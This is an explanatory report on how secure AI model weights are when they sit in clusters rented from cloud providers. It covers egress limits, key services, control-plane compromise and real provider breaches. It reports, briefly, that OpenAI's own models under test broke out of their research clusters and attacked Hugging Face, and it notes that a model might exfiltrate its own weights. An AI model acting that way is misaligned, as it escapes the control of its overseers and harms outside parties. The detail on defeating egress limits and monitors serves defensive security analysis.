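# Can a secured AI cluster rely on its cloud provider not being compromised?

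## What a secured AI cluster is and which parts of it the cloud provider controls

Most companies that build the most capable AI models run them on computers rented from a cloud provider, a company that operates data centres and rents out machines to customers, called tenants. The largest providers, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are called hyperscalers. A developer can protect rented machines by limiting which employees may log in, checking the code that runs there, and capping outgoing data. A group of machines that holds a model behind such controls is a secured cluster. However, much of this protection depends on hardware and software that the provider runs, so a claim that the cluster is secure usually depends on the assumption, sometimes unstated, that the provider itself is not compromised.

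### Weights, and why a running model needs them in readable form

The controls are meant to protect the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The weights and the architecture, a much shorter description of how to combine those numbers, make up the model. The weights are stored on disk as ordinary files. The largest models have between hundreds of billions and a few trillion weights, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, on how to run a model without letting the machines' operator see it. Moving weights out of the systems authorised to hold them is usually called exfiltration, whether a person or the model itself does it.

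Theft matters because running a stolen model costs far less than developing one. RAND (2024), the American research organisation whose five security levels for weights run from amateur attackers to the most capable states, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone with a copy of the weights avoids that expense, as well as the work of collecting data and doing the research. The thief needs only the architecture, which may be possible to infer from the weights, and computing power to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The developer can't monitor how the thief uses the model. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, adds that whoever holds the weights can remove the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests.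 The developer also can't take back a stolen copy, and RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

Encryption protects a file on a disk or crossing a network, but it does not protect a model in the same way while the model is running. To answer a request, the machine turns the user's input into numbers and multiplies them by the model's weights, layer after layer. According to the white paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, these operations need direct access to the values, and methods for computing on encrypted numbers are too immature for models of this size and speed. So the accelerators, the specialised chips that do the multiplying, must hold the decrypted weights in memory.

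Model weights must stay in the cluster nearly all the time. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) contrasts them with other valuable secrets that can stay permanently offline, such as the master keys behind website certificates and the keys to a cryptocurrency reserve. Weights are useful almost only when they are online, where customers can send them requests or researchers can train them further.

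### A rented cluster from the building up

For example, a developer might run a model of 2 terabytes (2,000 gigabytes) on rented machines. At two bytes per weight, the model has a trillion weights, well inside the range above. If each accelerator has 200 gigabytes of memory, one working copy fills ten of them, leaving no room for users' requests. The developer has put the machines on an isolated network with a single gateway for incoming requests and outgoing answers. An egress limit, which caps how much data may leave in a given time, holds the cluster to 20 gigabytes a day. That is enough for about five billion tokens of text, but copying out the full weights at that rate would take 100 days. The stored copy of the weights is encrypted, and central logs record who did what.

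The figures are invented, but the design is similar to those used in practice. McKay's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* lists the parts of the research clusters that OpenAI built on Microsoft's Azure cloud: Azure's identity service, a key management service, private network links, restrictions on outgoing traffic, and a rule that several people must approve any access to unreleased weights.

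The table shows who runs each layer of the example cluster. The division broadly follows the *Shared Responsibility Model* of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Under that model, AWS is responsible for everything from the host operating system and the virtualisation layer down to the physical security of the building, while the customer is responsible for the guest operating system and whatever runs on top of it.

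| Layer | Who runs it | What the tenant decides |
|---|---|---|
| Building, power and on-site staff | Provider, or a landlord under contract to it | Which region to rent in |
| Servers, accelerators and firmware | Provider; chipmakers write much of the firmware | Which type of machine to rent |
| Host operating system and hypervisor | Provider | Nothing |
| Network | Provider | The rules for its own part of the network |
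| Control plane | Provider | The orders it sends and which of its staff may send them |
| Storage and key service | Provider | What to encrypt and who may use which key |
| Guest operating systems, model code, staff accounts | Tenant | Everything |

The lowest layer is physical access to the machines. Technicians replace failed parts and dispose of old drives, and a tenant cannot supervise them. OpenAI's 2024 list of precautions for data centres includes two-person rules, bans on carrying storage devices in or out, and compulsory destruction of data. Only the data centre's operator can impose these. AWS accordingly classes physical controls among those that a customer "fully inherits" from it.

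The next part is the servers and their firmware, the low-level software inside the chips that starts before any operating system. When the model is loaded, its weights travel from storage through a server's main processor to the accelerators, which are physically separate chips. Because one copy of the model fills ten accelerators, the results of the calculation also cross the links between them.

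The hypervisor is software that runs on the hardware, divides one physical machine into several virtual machines and keeps them apart. To the tenant, each virtual machine looks like a whole computer. An ordinary hypervisor can read the memory of every virtual machine it manages. Confidential computing, hardware that keeps data encrypted in memory, is meant to prevent this. Some providers also rent out whole machines without a hypervisor, but they still control the firmware, the network and the control plane.

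The tenant writes the network rules, and the provider enforces them. In the example, the tenant decides that its machines may communicate only with each other and the gateway, and the provider's switches and network software drop any packet that breaks this rule. AWS divides duties in the same way, with the customer configuring the firewall around each machine and AWS supplying it.

The control plane is the provider's systems for creating machines, setting network rules and deciding who may do what. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe it as administration interfaces through which someone can shut down, duplicate or reconfigure services, including security policies. A person with enough authority there does not need to break into the machine that holds the weights, because they can change the rules around it. Tenants use the control plane through their own accounts. The provider's operators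 may have separate access, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that outsiders may struggle to verify how well a provider restricts it.

The encrypted weights are kept in the provider's storage service, and their key is usually kept in the provider's key service. When a machine in the cluster starts up, it requests the key, and the key service checks the request against a policy the tenant wrote. For services such as storage, AWS also runs the operating system and platform, which it does not do for a rented machine, and the tenant only stores and retrieves data.

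The developer controls the rest: the guest operating systems, the software that serves the model, the staff accounts and the approvals. An engineer's stolen password may be enough to compromise these parts, even if the provider makes no mistakes. Thiergart said in 2025 that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, where a cloud provider could neither protect nor leak them.

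This split applies when a developer rents bare infrastructure. Developers also sell access to their models through the clouds' own AI services, such as Amazon's Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI, where the customer calls a ready-made interface. In that case, the provider may also run some of the table's upper layers.

### The provider assumption

In security engineering, a system's trusted computing base is the set of every component whose failure alone would break a given security property. Calling a component "trusted" means only that the property depends on it, not that the component is trustworthy.

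Which components belong to the base depends on the property being protected. If the property is that the service stays up, the base may well include the power supply. If it is that nobody unauthorised obtains the weights, the power supply doesn't belong, but the hypervisor does, because a hypervisor that leaks memory is enough to leak the weights. The storage service alone is outside the base for this second property, since someone who copies the example cluster's disks gets 2 terabytes of encrypted data and no key. The key service alone would reveal only the key, without the data it decrypts. But one company runs both services, and an intruder or administrator with enough authority in the control plane might reach both. Assessing each component separately can therefore make the cluster look less dependent on its provider than it is.

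The provider assumption is the premise that the cloud provider's isolation and policy enforcement work as stated and are not under an attacker's control. For the example cluster it comes to this:

- The hypervisor and the hardware beneath it show the contents of the tenant's memory to nobody else.
- The network applies the rules that the tenant wrote, the egress limit among them.
- The control plane carries out only orders from people whom the tenant has authorised.
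- The storage and key services release data and keys only as the tenant's policy allows, and the provider's logs are true.

The definition needs both halves. An undiscovered flaw in the hypervisor violates the first half, even if every employee of the provider is honest. The second half is violated if a thief is giving the hypervisor instructions, however well the hypervisor is built. Provider compromise means any state in which the assumption is false, whether the cause is a flaw, an intruder, an employee, a decision by the company or a government order.

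The developer claims that the weights will stay where they are if the provider assumption holds and the developer's own controls work. If the assumption fails, the weights have not necessarily been stolen, but the claim no longer gives a reason to think they are safe.

In 2024, OpenAI's list of measures for future infrastructure included strong controls against risks from the infrastructure provider itself. These controls would prevent unauthorised cloud engineers and data-centre technicians, and outsiders misusing their credentials, from reaching the model weights. OpenAI presented this as a goal that would take research and investment.

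AWS divides security duties between itself and its customers. AWS is responsible for security "of" the cloud, which includes patching flaws in its infrastructure, and the customer is responsible for security "in" the cloud, which includes patching its guest operating systems. This division settles who is to blame after a failure, but it doesn't show how well either side does its job. The hypervisor could have a flaw today even though AWS is responsible for patching it. A developer could meet all of its own obligations and still lose the weights through a failure on the provider's side. Customers need separate evidence that AWS does its part, and AWS points them to its compliance documents for that.

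### Who hosts whom in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI, the two largest independent developers, each use several hosts. Anthropic (2026) names Amazon as its primary cloud provider. It trains and runs Claude on Amazon's, Google's and Nvidia's chips and sells it through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports from the company's stock-market prospectus that SpaceX is now a supplier alongside Amazon, Google and Microsoft. OpenAI's biggest signed contracts are with Oracle (about $300 billion) and Microsoft ($250 billion), according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026), from the investor newsletter AIStockWire. Amazon is also a large supplier to OpenAI. These sums are commitments for years ahead, so they are better evidence of where the developers' machines will be than of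 where their model weights are now. OpenAI also uses smaller firms. Dina (2026), in *TensorWave OpenAI deal*, reports a six-year contract with TensorWave for 457 megawatts of capacity.

Hosting copies of a model with several providers protects the developer against a shortage or a price rise, but it makes the weights more likely to be stolen. A thief needs only one copy, so every provider that holds one must remain uncompromised. Suppose, for illustration, that each provider had a 2% chance per year of a compromise that exposed the weights, independently of the others. The annual risk would be 2% with one provider and 1 − 0.98⁴, or nearly 8%, with four.

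Anthropic's prospectus, as Forlini reports it, describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as suppliers that are also investors, customers and competitors with their own AI products. Partly to depend on them less, Anthropic has begun to lease data centres under a programme called Anthropic Direct, in which outside partners obtain the sites and power and manage the facilities. OpenAI has leased a 10-gigawatt campus from an energy company owned by SoftBank, according to Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*. Leases like these can give the developer control of the hypervisor and the control plane, but another company still owns the building and employs at least some of the people who work there.

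Google is both the developer and the cloud provider for its Gemini models, which it trains and serves on its own chips in its own data centres. No contract separates the two roles, and the provider has no competitive motive to act against the developer. Google's security staff can also read the hypervisor's source code and question the people who maintain it, which an outside tenant generally cannot. But the team responsible for Gemini's weights still has to assume that the parts of Google that run the network, the control plane and the key service are not compromised. A flaw, an intruder or a dishonest employee in those departments would expose the weights much as it would expose a tenant's.

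## Which defences against exfiltration depend on the provider

A published list of security controls may not show who operates them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) names ten controls that protect Claude's weights. Some run on Anthropic's own laptops and others inside the cloud, a difference that matters if the cloud provider is compromised.

Most defences against exfiltration fall into seven kinds: network isolation, limits on outbound data, identity and access policy, two-person approval, encrypted storage, rules on which software may run, and logs with alarms. Each needs a component that blocks or records forbidden actions. The developer usually writes the rules, but if the provider runs that component, an intruder with enough authority in the provider's systems may be able to override them without accessing the developer's accounts.

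### Networks, identities and approvals

Network isolation depends on the provider because the provider's switches and host software enforce the rules the developer writes. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes a set-up on Microsoft's Azure cloud in which outgoing traffic could reach only internet destinations on an approved list. OpenAI kept that list short by using private links, which connect machines to cloud services without crossing the public internet.

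OpenAI also set network rules in Kubernetes, software that distributes work across many machines. A tenant can run this layer itself, inside the cluster. However, Kubernetes runs on the provider's hypervisor, and every packet it lets through still crosses the provider's network.

If an attacker controls the provider's network, the cluster's machines can send data anywhere. To get the weights, the attacker still needs someone or something inside the cluster to send them, or another way to read them.

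Access policy depends on an identity service, which checks who is logging in and issues a digital pass. Storage and other services then compare the pass with the developer's policy. OpenAI's research clusters used Microsoft's Entra ID, which also looks for unusual logins. Anyone opening the storage that held weights needed authorisation through Azure.

Anthropic has several protections against stolen credentials. Employees log in with hardware keys that resist fake login pages, and only from company-approved devices. Users of privileged cloud accounts have to log in again every hour. Sensitive systems also reject requests from outside approved network locations, so a stolen credential should be useless on the thief's own machines.

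These measures make it much harder to impersonate an employee. They do little against an intruder who controls the identity service itself, because that intruder can issue a valid pass in any employee's name without logging in. The rule about network locations might still block the request, but where the cloud enforces that rule, it also depends on the provider.

Two-person approval is the defence that looks most like the developer's own. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes it among the stricter safeguards the company introduced with Claude Opus 4. An employee who needs access to weights authenticates with a physical security key and gives a reason. A second person must authorise the request when it is made, and the permission expires automatically. One stolen account is therefore less likely to expose the weights. OpenAI's similar service, AccessManager,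 sends each request to the approvers named in a policy and requires several of them to approve access to weights.

OpenAI uses its own software, AccessManager, to decide who gets access. The storage service enforces those decisions by refusing anyone without a grant, and in OpenAI's 2024 design it checked authorisation through Azure. Someone with enough authority in Azure's control plane could presumably create a grant directly, without anyone at OpenAI being asked to approve it. The two-person rule protects the weights from the developer's own staff and from anyone who steals their accounts. The provider's internal rules determine whether its operators' actions also need two people's approval.

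### Keys, approved software and logs

The encryption of stored weights is mathematically strong no matter who owns the disks. Its weak point is the provider's control plane, where an intruder may get both the encrypted files and the key. The developer can keep the master key on its own hardware outside the cloud, so that the provider no longer runs the key service. However, a working key or the decrypted weights must still enter the rented machines before the model can run.

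In a related control, Anthropic uses "cloud-native policy enforcement" to prevent anyone from writing weights to storage outside its security perimeter. The cloud's own policy system blocks the write. This is a sensible defence against a careless or dishonest employee, and one of the clearest published examples of a control that the provider enforces.

Approved-software rules allow only programs on a list to run. Anthropic applies them to employees' devices, where they block malware that might steal a login. The cloud provider isn't involved in enforcing these rules, so they keep working on those devices even if it is compromised. In the cluster, OpenAI used Kubernetes admission policies, which limit each workload's privileges and network access before it starts. OpenAI also required several people to approve infrastructure code before it went live, and Anthropic requires cryptographic signatures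 on changes to its most sensitive code.

The developer runs all of these checks, but in the cluster they run on top of the provider's hypervisor, which can ordinarily alter the memory of the program doing the checking. Even a rule that is entirely the developer's own can therefore give no protection against the provider.

Logs let someone notice a theft in time to stop it, or at least learn of it afterwards. Anthropic collects its logs centrally and searches them automatically for anomalies. In July 2026, models under test in OpenAI's research clusters broke into the AI-hosting company Hugging Face. OpenAI then set a common baseline of monitoring for all its research environments, covering identity, network and control-plane activity. In a rented cloud, the raw records of all three come largely from the provider's systems.

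A developer can immediately copy those records to storage that the provider doesn't control, which prevents an intruder from deleting them later. Copying doesn't help if the records were false when the provider's systems wrote them. Records from inside the developer's machines are harder to fake consistently. Decoys can also help. Anthropic plants honeypots, which are fake targets that no honest person has a reason to open.

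The developer runs even fewer of the systems that enforce these defences when it sells a model through the provider's own AI service, such as Amazon's Bedrock. Anthropic requires these partners to have equivalent controls, including role-based access, audit logs, protection against insiders and approval for access to model deployments. The list doesn't include egress limits, though it may not be complete.

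### How much time an egress limit buys

An egress limit works even if it never stops the thief outright, because it makes the theft slow enough for someone to notice. If S is the size of the weights in bits and B is the rate at which data can leave in bits per second, copying them out takes

t = S / B

The example cluster's 2 terabytes are 2 × 10¹² bytes, or 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. At 10 megabits per second, a slow home connection, copying them takes 1.6 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 18.5 days. At 100 gigabits per second, an ordinary speed between machines in a data centre, it takes 160 seconds. At the cluster's own limit of 20 gigabytes a day, which averages about 1.9 megabits per second, it takes 100 days.

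| Rate | Time to copy 2 terabytes | Gone after an hour | Gone after a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 megabits per second | 100 days | 0.04% | 1% |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 0.2% | 5.4% |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 22.5% | Everything |
| 100 gigabits per second | 160 seconds | Everything | Everything |

The developer needs t to exceed the time it takes for an alarm to reach a person and for that person to cut the connection. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives an idea of how long that might be. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitors surface concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff who can't rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes are expected to pause the work. These monitors examine what models do, so a monitor of network volume could be faster or slower. A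 response of about an hour would leave plenty of time at 10 megabits per second but would come too late at 100 gigabits per second.

S can be smaller than it looks, because a thief could round each weight from two bytes to half a byte before copying. Many people run models this way, with some loss of quality. The thief would then have only 500 gigabytes to move, which would take 4.6 days instead of 18.5. B has to be the total for the cluster, because ten exits limited to 10 megabits per second each add up to 100.

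Legitimate traffic can slow a thief down, but it can also require exceptions that a thief could exploit. If customers already use 15 of the 20 gigabytes a day, a thief who doesn't want to crowd them out has only 5, and the full copy takes 400 days. But the developer sometimes has to move the weights itself, for instance to a second provider before a launch. It won't wait 100 days, so it needs an authorised exception to the limit, and a thief who can use that exception avoids the limit. Anthropic's 2025 report lists reducing "exceptions and bypasses" among the improvements the company still had to make to its controls in general.

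Anthropic has written more about egress limits than about most of its controls. In 2025 it called them "preliminary" and considered them more experimental than its other measures, most of which follow established practice elsewhere. To introduce the limits, the company had to find out how data was leaving its internal systems, which also made it better at detecting intrusions. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic still lists the limits and says they make stealing multi-terabyte weights slower and easier to detect. In these descriptions, it specifies neither the permitted rate nor the component that enforces it.

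In the long term, Anthropic expects to lower the limits until stealing the weights before anyone notices is very difficult, "even if an attacker has otherwise significantly compromised our systems". The word "otherwise" implies that the attacker has compromised neither the alarm nor the component that enforces the limit.

If the attacker controls the enforcer, B rises from the limit in the developer's policy to the capacity of the cable. In the example, raising the rate from 10 megabits to 100 gigabits per second cuts the time by a factor of 10,000, from 18.5 days to under three minutes. An alarm outside the attacker's control might still go off, but a person who reads it three minutes later is too late. If the limit holds but the attacker silences the alarm, the theft still finishes after 18.5 days. The limit therefore provides useful time only if the attacker doesn't control its enforcer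 and the alarm reaches someone whom the attacker can't mislead through the same systems.

Anthropic also sees egress limits as a step towards air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the outside and so bring B close to zero. In May 2026, it wrote in its regularly updated safety roadmap that it doubted isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototype isolated environments, mainly to measure how much they slow down its staff, and it planned to run some models in such environments soon.

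### When several layers count as one

The table below lists the seven defences and their enforcers. The last column assumes that an attacker controls only the enforcer in that row and that everything else still works.

| Defence | Enforcer | Who runs it | What is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | Switches and host network software | Provider | Encryption of the stored copy; any exit that the developer owns |
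| Egress limit | Network software or a gateway | Provider, unless the developer owns the gateway | The list of approved destinations; alarms, probably too late |
| Identity and access policy | Identity service and the services that check its passes | Provider | Keys held outside the cloud; alarms |
| Approval by two people | Approval software; storage service | Developer; provider | Encryption; logs of the new grant |
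| Encrypted storage | Key service | Provider, unless the developer holds the keys | The storage service's own access checks |
| Approved-software rules | Software on laptops and in the cluster | Developer, though on the provider's machines in the cluster | Network isolation and the egress limit |
| Logs and alarms | Logging services and the developer's analysis | Both | The other six defences, with nobody watching them |

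In every row, some defence remains, but most of the remaining defences also belong to the provider. They could therefore fail together. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which a single cause disables several safeguards that were supposed to back each other up. Here the usual cause would be a compromised control plane, because it can change the network rules, the access policy, the key policy and the logging settings.

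Suppose, using invented numbers, that an intruder has a 10% chance of defeating each of three layers of defence, and that the three chances are independent. The chance of defeating all three is then 0.1%. If one control plane can switch off all three layers, and the intruder has a 2% chance of taking it over, the total risk is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001, or about 2.1%, which is 21 times as high. An equally strong fourth layer under the same control plane lowers the risk only to about 2.01%. If the fourth layer is outside the control plane, and the intruder can't go around it, the risk falls to about 0.2%.

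In the example cluster, the limit of 20 gigabytes a day, the network logs, the alarm and the emergency stop all depend on the provider, so none of them protects against an intruder with an operator's authority in the provider's control plane. The intruder can change what the logs record and lift the limit, so a theft that should have taken 100 days can take minutes. The developer's security team would still see a normal day, because its dashboard uses the provider's logs. Even if a member of the team became suspicious, the usual way to cut the cluster off is to send an order to the same control plane.

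The provider's security staff may still notice the intruder, or a process inside the developer's virtual machines may still record that something is reading the weights. Neither is certain to happen within minutes.

OpenAI drew a similar lesson from the Hugging Face incident, in which the attackers were its own models. In its technical report, OpenAI argues that each security objective needs several overlapping and independent controls, so that an attacker has to defeat all of them at once. It also warns that attackers may target the systems that enforce these controls. During 2026, OpenAI changed its research clusters accordingly, and high-risk workloads now have two separate layers of network isolation, one around the sandbox where code runs and one in the wider cluster. Gateways and independent firewalls limit outgoing connections, and further controls are meant to stop a compromised workload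 or service from changing its own network boundary. OpenAI also monitors approved connections for unusual volumes of data.

The 2024 design used private links to keep traffic off the internet, but the 2026 report counts them, along with shared services and cloud infrastructure, among the systems that could give a workload an indirect route outside. OpenAI has since removed some shared services and reduced standing privileges, which are permissions that stay active even when nobody is using them.

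In November 2026 OpenAI went further. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), it now trains its models without live internet access, and work pauses automatically if a model gets online. A system called Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt a job. If Control Room becomes unavailable, output from the most capable research models stops too. This helps against common-mode failure, since an attacker gains nothing by simply switching Control Room off, but it would be harder to stop an attacker who could make it falsely report that all was well.

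OpenAI's new architecture accounts for the possible compromise of a workload, a service, a single machine or even a whole cluster, which improves on a design with one barrier. But two firewalls with separate software and separate rules can still be managed through the same cloud control plane. Against an attacker who has compromised that control plane, they count as one layer rather than two.

### What a developer-owned gateway adds

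Suppose instead that everything leaving the example cluster has to pass through a gateway that the developer owns, a physical machine with its own limit of 20 gigabytes a day. The gateway counts the data itself and sends alarms to the developer's staff over a separate connection. The intruder in the provider's control plane lifts the provider's limit and falsifies its logs as before, but the gateway still holds the traffic to 20 gigabytes a day, so the theft again takes 100 days. The developer can also switch the gateway off without sending the provider an order.

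The gateway must actually be outside the provider's control. Many tenants configure the gateway software themselves but run it on virtual machines in the same cloud. An intruder in the provider's hypervisor, which runs beneath the gateway, could still change the limit. This kind of gateway does help against a thief who has stolen only an employee's account.

The harder condition to meet is that the gateway is the only way out of the cluster. The gateway limits only the data that passes through it. A rented cluster also connects to the provider's storage service and to the networks the provider uses to manage its machines, and the provider decides where those connections lead. An intruder who controls the network could send the weights by another route, and the gateway's counter would show nothing unusual. A developer using the gateway must therefore still assume that the provider's network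 has no other exit. This assumption is narrower than trusting the provider's own limit and logs, and it is easier to check, particularly when the developer rents a whole building and can trace the cables.

Physical access defeats even this design. A technician can add a cable that bypasses the gateway, or carry hardware out of the building. Two terabytes fit on one small drive, and carrying it out in ten minutes moves data at about 27 gigabits per second, more than 2,000 times the 10-megabit rate. Encryption makes a drive stolen from the storage system useless without the key, and taking the readable weights from the memory of running machines requires much more skill and equipment. But no egress limit would slow the theft, and no network log would record it.

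Developers that run more of their own hardware take on more of this problem. In October 2026, Anthropic added physical security and platform security to its roadmap goals because it was building up its own data centres and using more bare-metal machines, which run without a provider's hypervisor. It had used prototype isolated environments to test how people would work without outside connections, but had not focused on matching physical controls.

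## What it means for a cloud provider to be compromised, and how often it has happened

A cloud provider can be compromised even if all its employees are honest, and it can hand over a customer's data without being hacked. The provider assumption can fail in five ways. The table shows what each failure would give someone who wants the weights in the example cluster, and what obstacles they would still face.

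| What has gone wrong | What the attacker gains | What may still protect the weights | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flaw lets one tenant reach another | Data in shared memory, disks or networks | Renting whole machines; encryption of the stored copy | Often nobody until a researcher finds the flaw |
| An outsider gets into the identity system or control plane | Valid logins in other people's names, or the power to change the rules | Keys, gateways and alarms outside the cloud | The provider, or a tenant that studies its logs |
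| An employee abuses access | Whatever the job allows | The provider's internal approvals; encryption, against a technician | The provider's security staff |
| The company's leaders take the weights, or a government compels the company | Anything the provider can reach | Only what the provider can't override | Staff who carry out the order; perhaps never the tenant |
| Someone has tampered with hardware or firmware | Lasting control beneath the operating system | Encryption that doesn't rely on the altered part | Whoever inspects the firmware |

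These failures can overlap. A spy who takes a job as a technician may also tamper with hardware, and an intruder may use a flaw in the isolation between tenants to get into the control plane. The distinctions still matter to a developer, because a defence against one failure can be useless against another. Renting whole machines keeps hostile tenants off the developer's hardware but does not protect against a court order.

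### Flaws that let one customer reach another

Cloud computing is cheap partly because customers share equipment. If the software or hardware that separates them has a flaw, one customer may be able to read or change another's data. The attacker needs only an account and a workload on the same machine as the victim's, with no help from anyone at the provider.

*Rain* (Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that used an ordinary virtual machine on Google Cloud to recover the private key of a web server in another virtual machine on the same hardware. The attack, L1TF Reloaded, combined a processor flaw discovered in 2018, which providers thought they had contained, with a common pattern in hypervisor code that is harmless on its own. It succeeded in 25 of 28 attempts, which took 14 hours on average, and in all ten further attempts on a heavily loaded machine.

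On Amazon's cloud, the same method leaked only non-sensitive data about the host. Amazon's hypervisor keeps guest memory out of its own address space, so the attack could not make the hypervisor fetch that memory.

Hertogh and colleagues attacked only their own virtual machines, on hardware they had rented exclusively, and both companies had agreed to the experiments in advance. But the companies' monitoring systems detected nothing during several months of experiments, although Google had been looking for some attacks of this type since 2018. Google accepted that the attack was a direct threat to its customers, paid the researchers more than $150,000 and added another layer of protection.

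The attack read about one byte per second. At that speed, copying the example cluster's 2 terabytes would take more than 60,000 years, but reading the web server's key took only about 24 minutes once the researchers had found it. A leak like this therefore threatens the key to the stored weights far more than the weights themselves, though a thief with the key would still need to obtain the encrypted files. The cluster's egress limit wouldn't slow the leak, because the stolen data would leave through the attacker's own virtual machine.

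In 2026, researchers found several faster ways to escape a virtual machine. All of them used flaws in KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, on which both Amazon and Google base their own. A flaw called Januscape, which affected machines with Intel and AMD processors, came to light in July after 16 years in the code. Its finder received $250,000 for reporting it, according to *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes*. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement* (2026) warned that a working demonstration was public, though the university knew of no attacks. Zapscape, which followed a month later, let a virtual machine run code with full authority over its host, as described in VirtFusion's *Zapscape (CVE-2026-64561)* (2026).

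Researchers tested a third flaw on a commercial cloud, DigitalOcean, and could read about 127 gigabytes of the host's memory from a virtual machine, according to The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026). On a shared server, that memory can include other customers' virtual machines. In a separate test on their own hardware, the researchers also changed the memory of the host's operating system. DigitalOcean confirmed the flaw and patched its machines. Many other providers were never exposed, because the flaw affects only AMD hosts with a particular feature switched on.

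There were no reports of anyone using this flaw outside research. But there was also no guidance on how to detect past attempts, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that none occurred.

The DigitalOcean case also raises the question of whether a flaw counts as a compromise before anyone exploits it. Programmers introduced the flaw in 2022 while fixing a different one. For almost four years, isolation on the affected machines did not work as stated, so the provider assumption was false there even if no attacker knew it. For machines open to Januscape, it was false for up to 16 years. If a usable flaw is enough to count as a compromise, some part of a large provider is probably compromised at any given time. The research shows how often usable flaws exist, but not how often attackers use them.

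Hypervisor flaws may matter less for the largest models than these cases suggest. Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt (2026), in *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*, write that frontier developers use bare-metal clusters, so no other customer's virtual machine runs beside the weights. The weights also stay mostly in the accelerators' memory and only pass through the server's memory on the way there. But a developer may still run supporting services, such as a gateway or a key manager, on shared machines.

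Renting whole machines also leaves the network, storage and monitoring shared. Nanos and colleagues, who write for the research firm SemiAnalysis, tested these between April and July 2026 at neoclouds, newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. They examined 32 clusters from 25 providers and found failures that needed no new technique, only outdated software and wrong settings:

- On one provider's internal network, a tenant could list 532 machine names and connections, some of which belonged to other customers.
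- A monitoring dashboard used a key that could read every tenant's logs and measurements. The tenants included banks and a national intelligence agency.
- At a provider whose software was more than two years out of date, the testers ran their own code on another tenant's part of the cluster. They had arranged for both tenants to be their own.

The providers fixed what the testers reported. The results matter for developers that spread their models over many hosts, since OpenAI and Anthropic both rent from neoclouds. A hyperscaler's record is weak evidence about the security of a young company that has just assembled its first large cluster. But the results aren't a failure rate for the industry, and they don't show that any provider holding frontier weights was among the worst.

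Established companies make such mistakes too. In September 2026, Cloudflare (2026) disclosed that outside researchers had found a flaw in its container service that could expose data left on disks by earlier customers' workloads. A thief could not use leftover data that the developer had encrypted, but could use a temporary copy of the weights that a program had written in readable form.

### An outsider who can issue valid logins

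The best-documented compromise of a large cloud provider began in May 2023. A group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, which investigators link to the Chinese government, read email from 22 organisations and 503 personal accounts. Its victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The group took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The board was a US body of officials and industry experts that investigated major cyber incidents.

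Storm-0558 had a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016. Microsoft's identity system uses such keys to sign digital passes, so anyone with the key can produce their own passes. This key was for consumer accounts, and Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021. Passes signed with it should never have opened a government department's mailbox, but they did because of a separate flaw in how Microsoft checked passes. Together, the key and the flaw gave access to practically any account in Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations.

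The State Department was the first victim to notice the intrusion. On June 15, its security staff saw unusual access to its mail system, and the next day an alert they had written, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", flagged the same activity. The alert relied on a detailed log that Microsoft supplied only with a more expensive licence, which few if any other victims had. Microsoft at first assumed that the intruders had stolen a password or compromised a device. It did not realise until June 26 that they were forging authentication tokens.

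Other victims had much less evidence. When Microsoft told the Commerce Department about the intrusion, the department switched on the detailed log, but it recorded only new activity. Microsoft had not kept the earlier data for customers without the licence.

Nobody has publicly explained how Storm-0558 obtained the key. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses, including that the group used a quantum computer and that an insider stole the key when it was made. In September 2023, Microsoft announced that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a computer's memory saved when the machine fails. It soon realised that it had no evidence of a dump containing the key, but it corrected the announcement only in March 2024, after the Cyber Safety Review Board had repeatedly asked about it. Microsoft found no sign of a break-in to the identity system and no evidence of a malicious insider.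 It suspects a link to a 2021 intrusion, in which the same group entered Microsoft's corporate network through an engineer from a company Microsoft had just bought, but it has no direct evidence of one. It is also unknown whether the group took other keys.

This is a provider compromise by any reading of the definition, since Microsoft's systems accepted orders from people whom no tenant had authorised.

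Logging still worked as a defence, because Storm-0558 could sign access passes but didn't control the system that recorded their use. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, concluded that the group could not have avoided leaving entries in the detailed log. Microsoft missed the intrusion. The tenant that caught it paid for the detailed log and had spent three years learning what normal access looked like.

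Detection still took weeks, and an egress limit that protects the weights when a theft is detected within an hour may not protect them for that long. Storm-0558 had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks. At 20 gigabytes a day, a thief could take 840 gigabytes from the example cluster in that time, which is less than half of the full weights but more than the 500-gigabyte copy with rounded numbers. If customers' traffic left only 5 gigabytes a day to spare, the thief would get 210 gigabytes.

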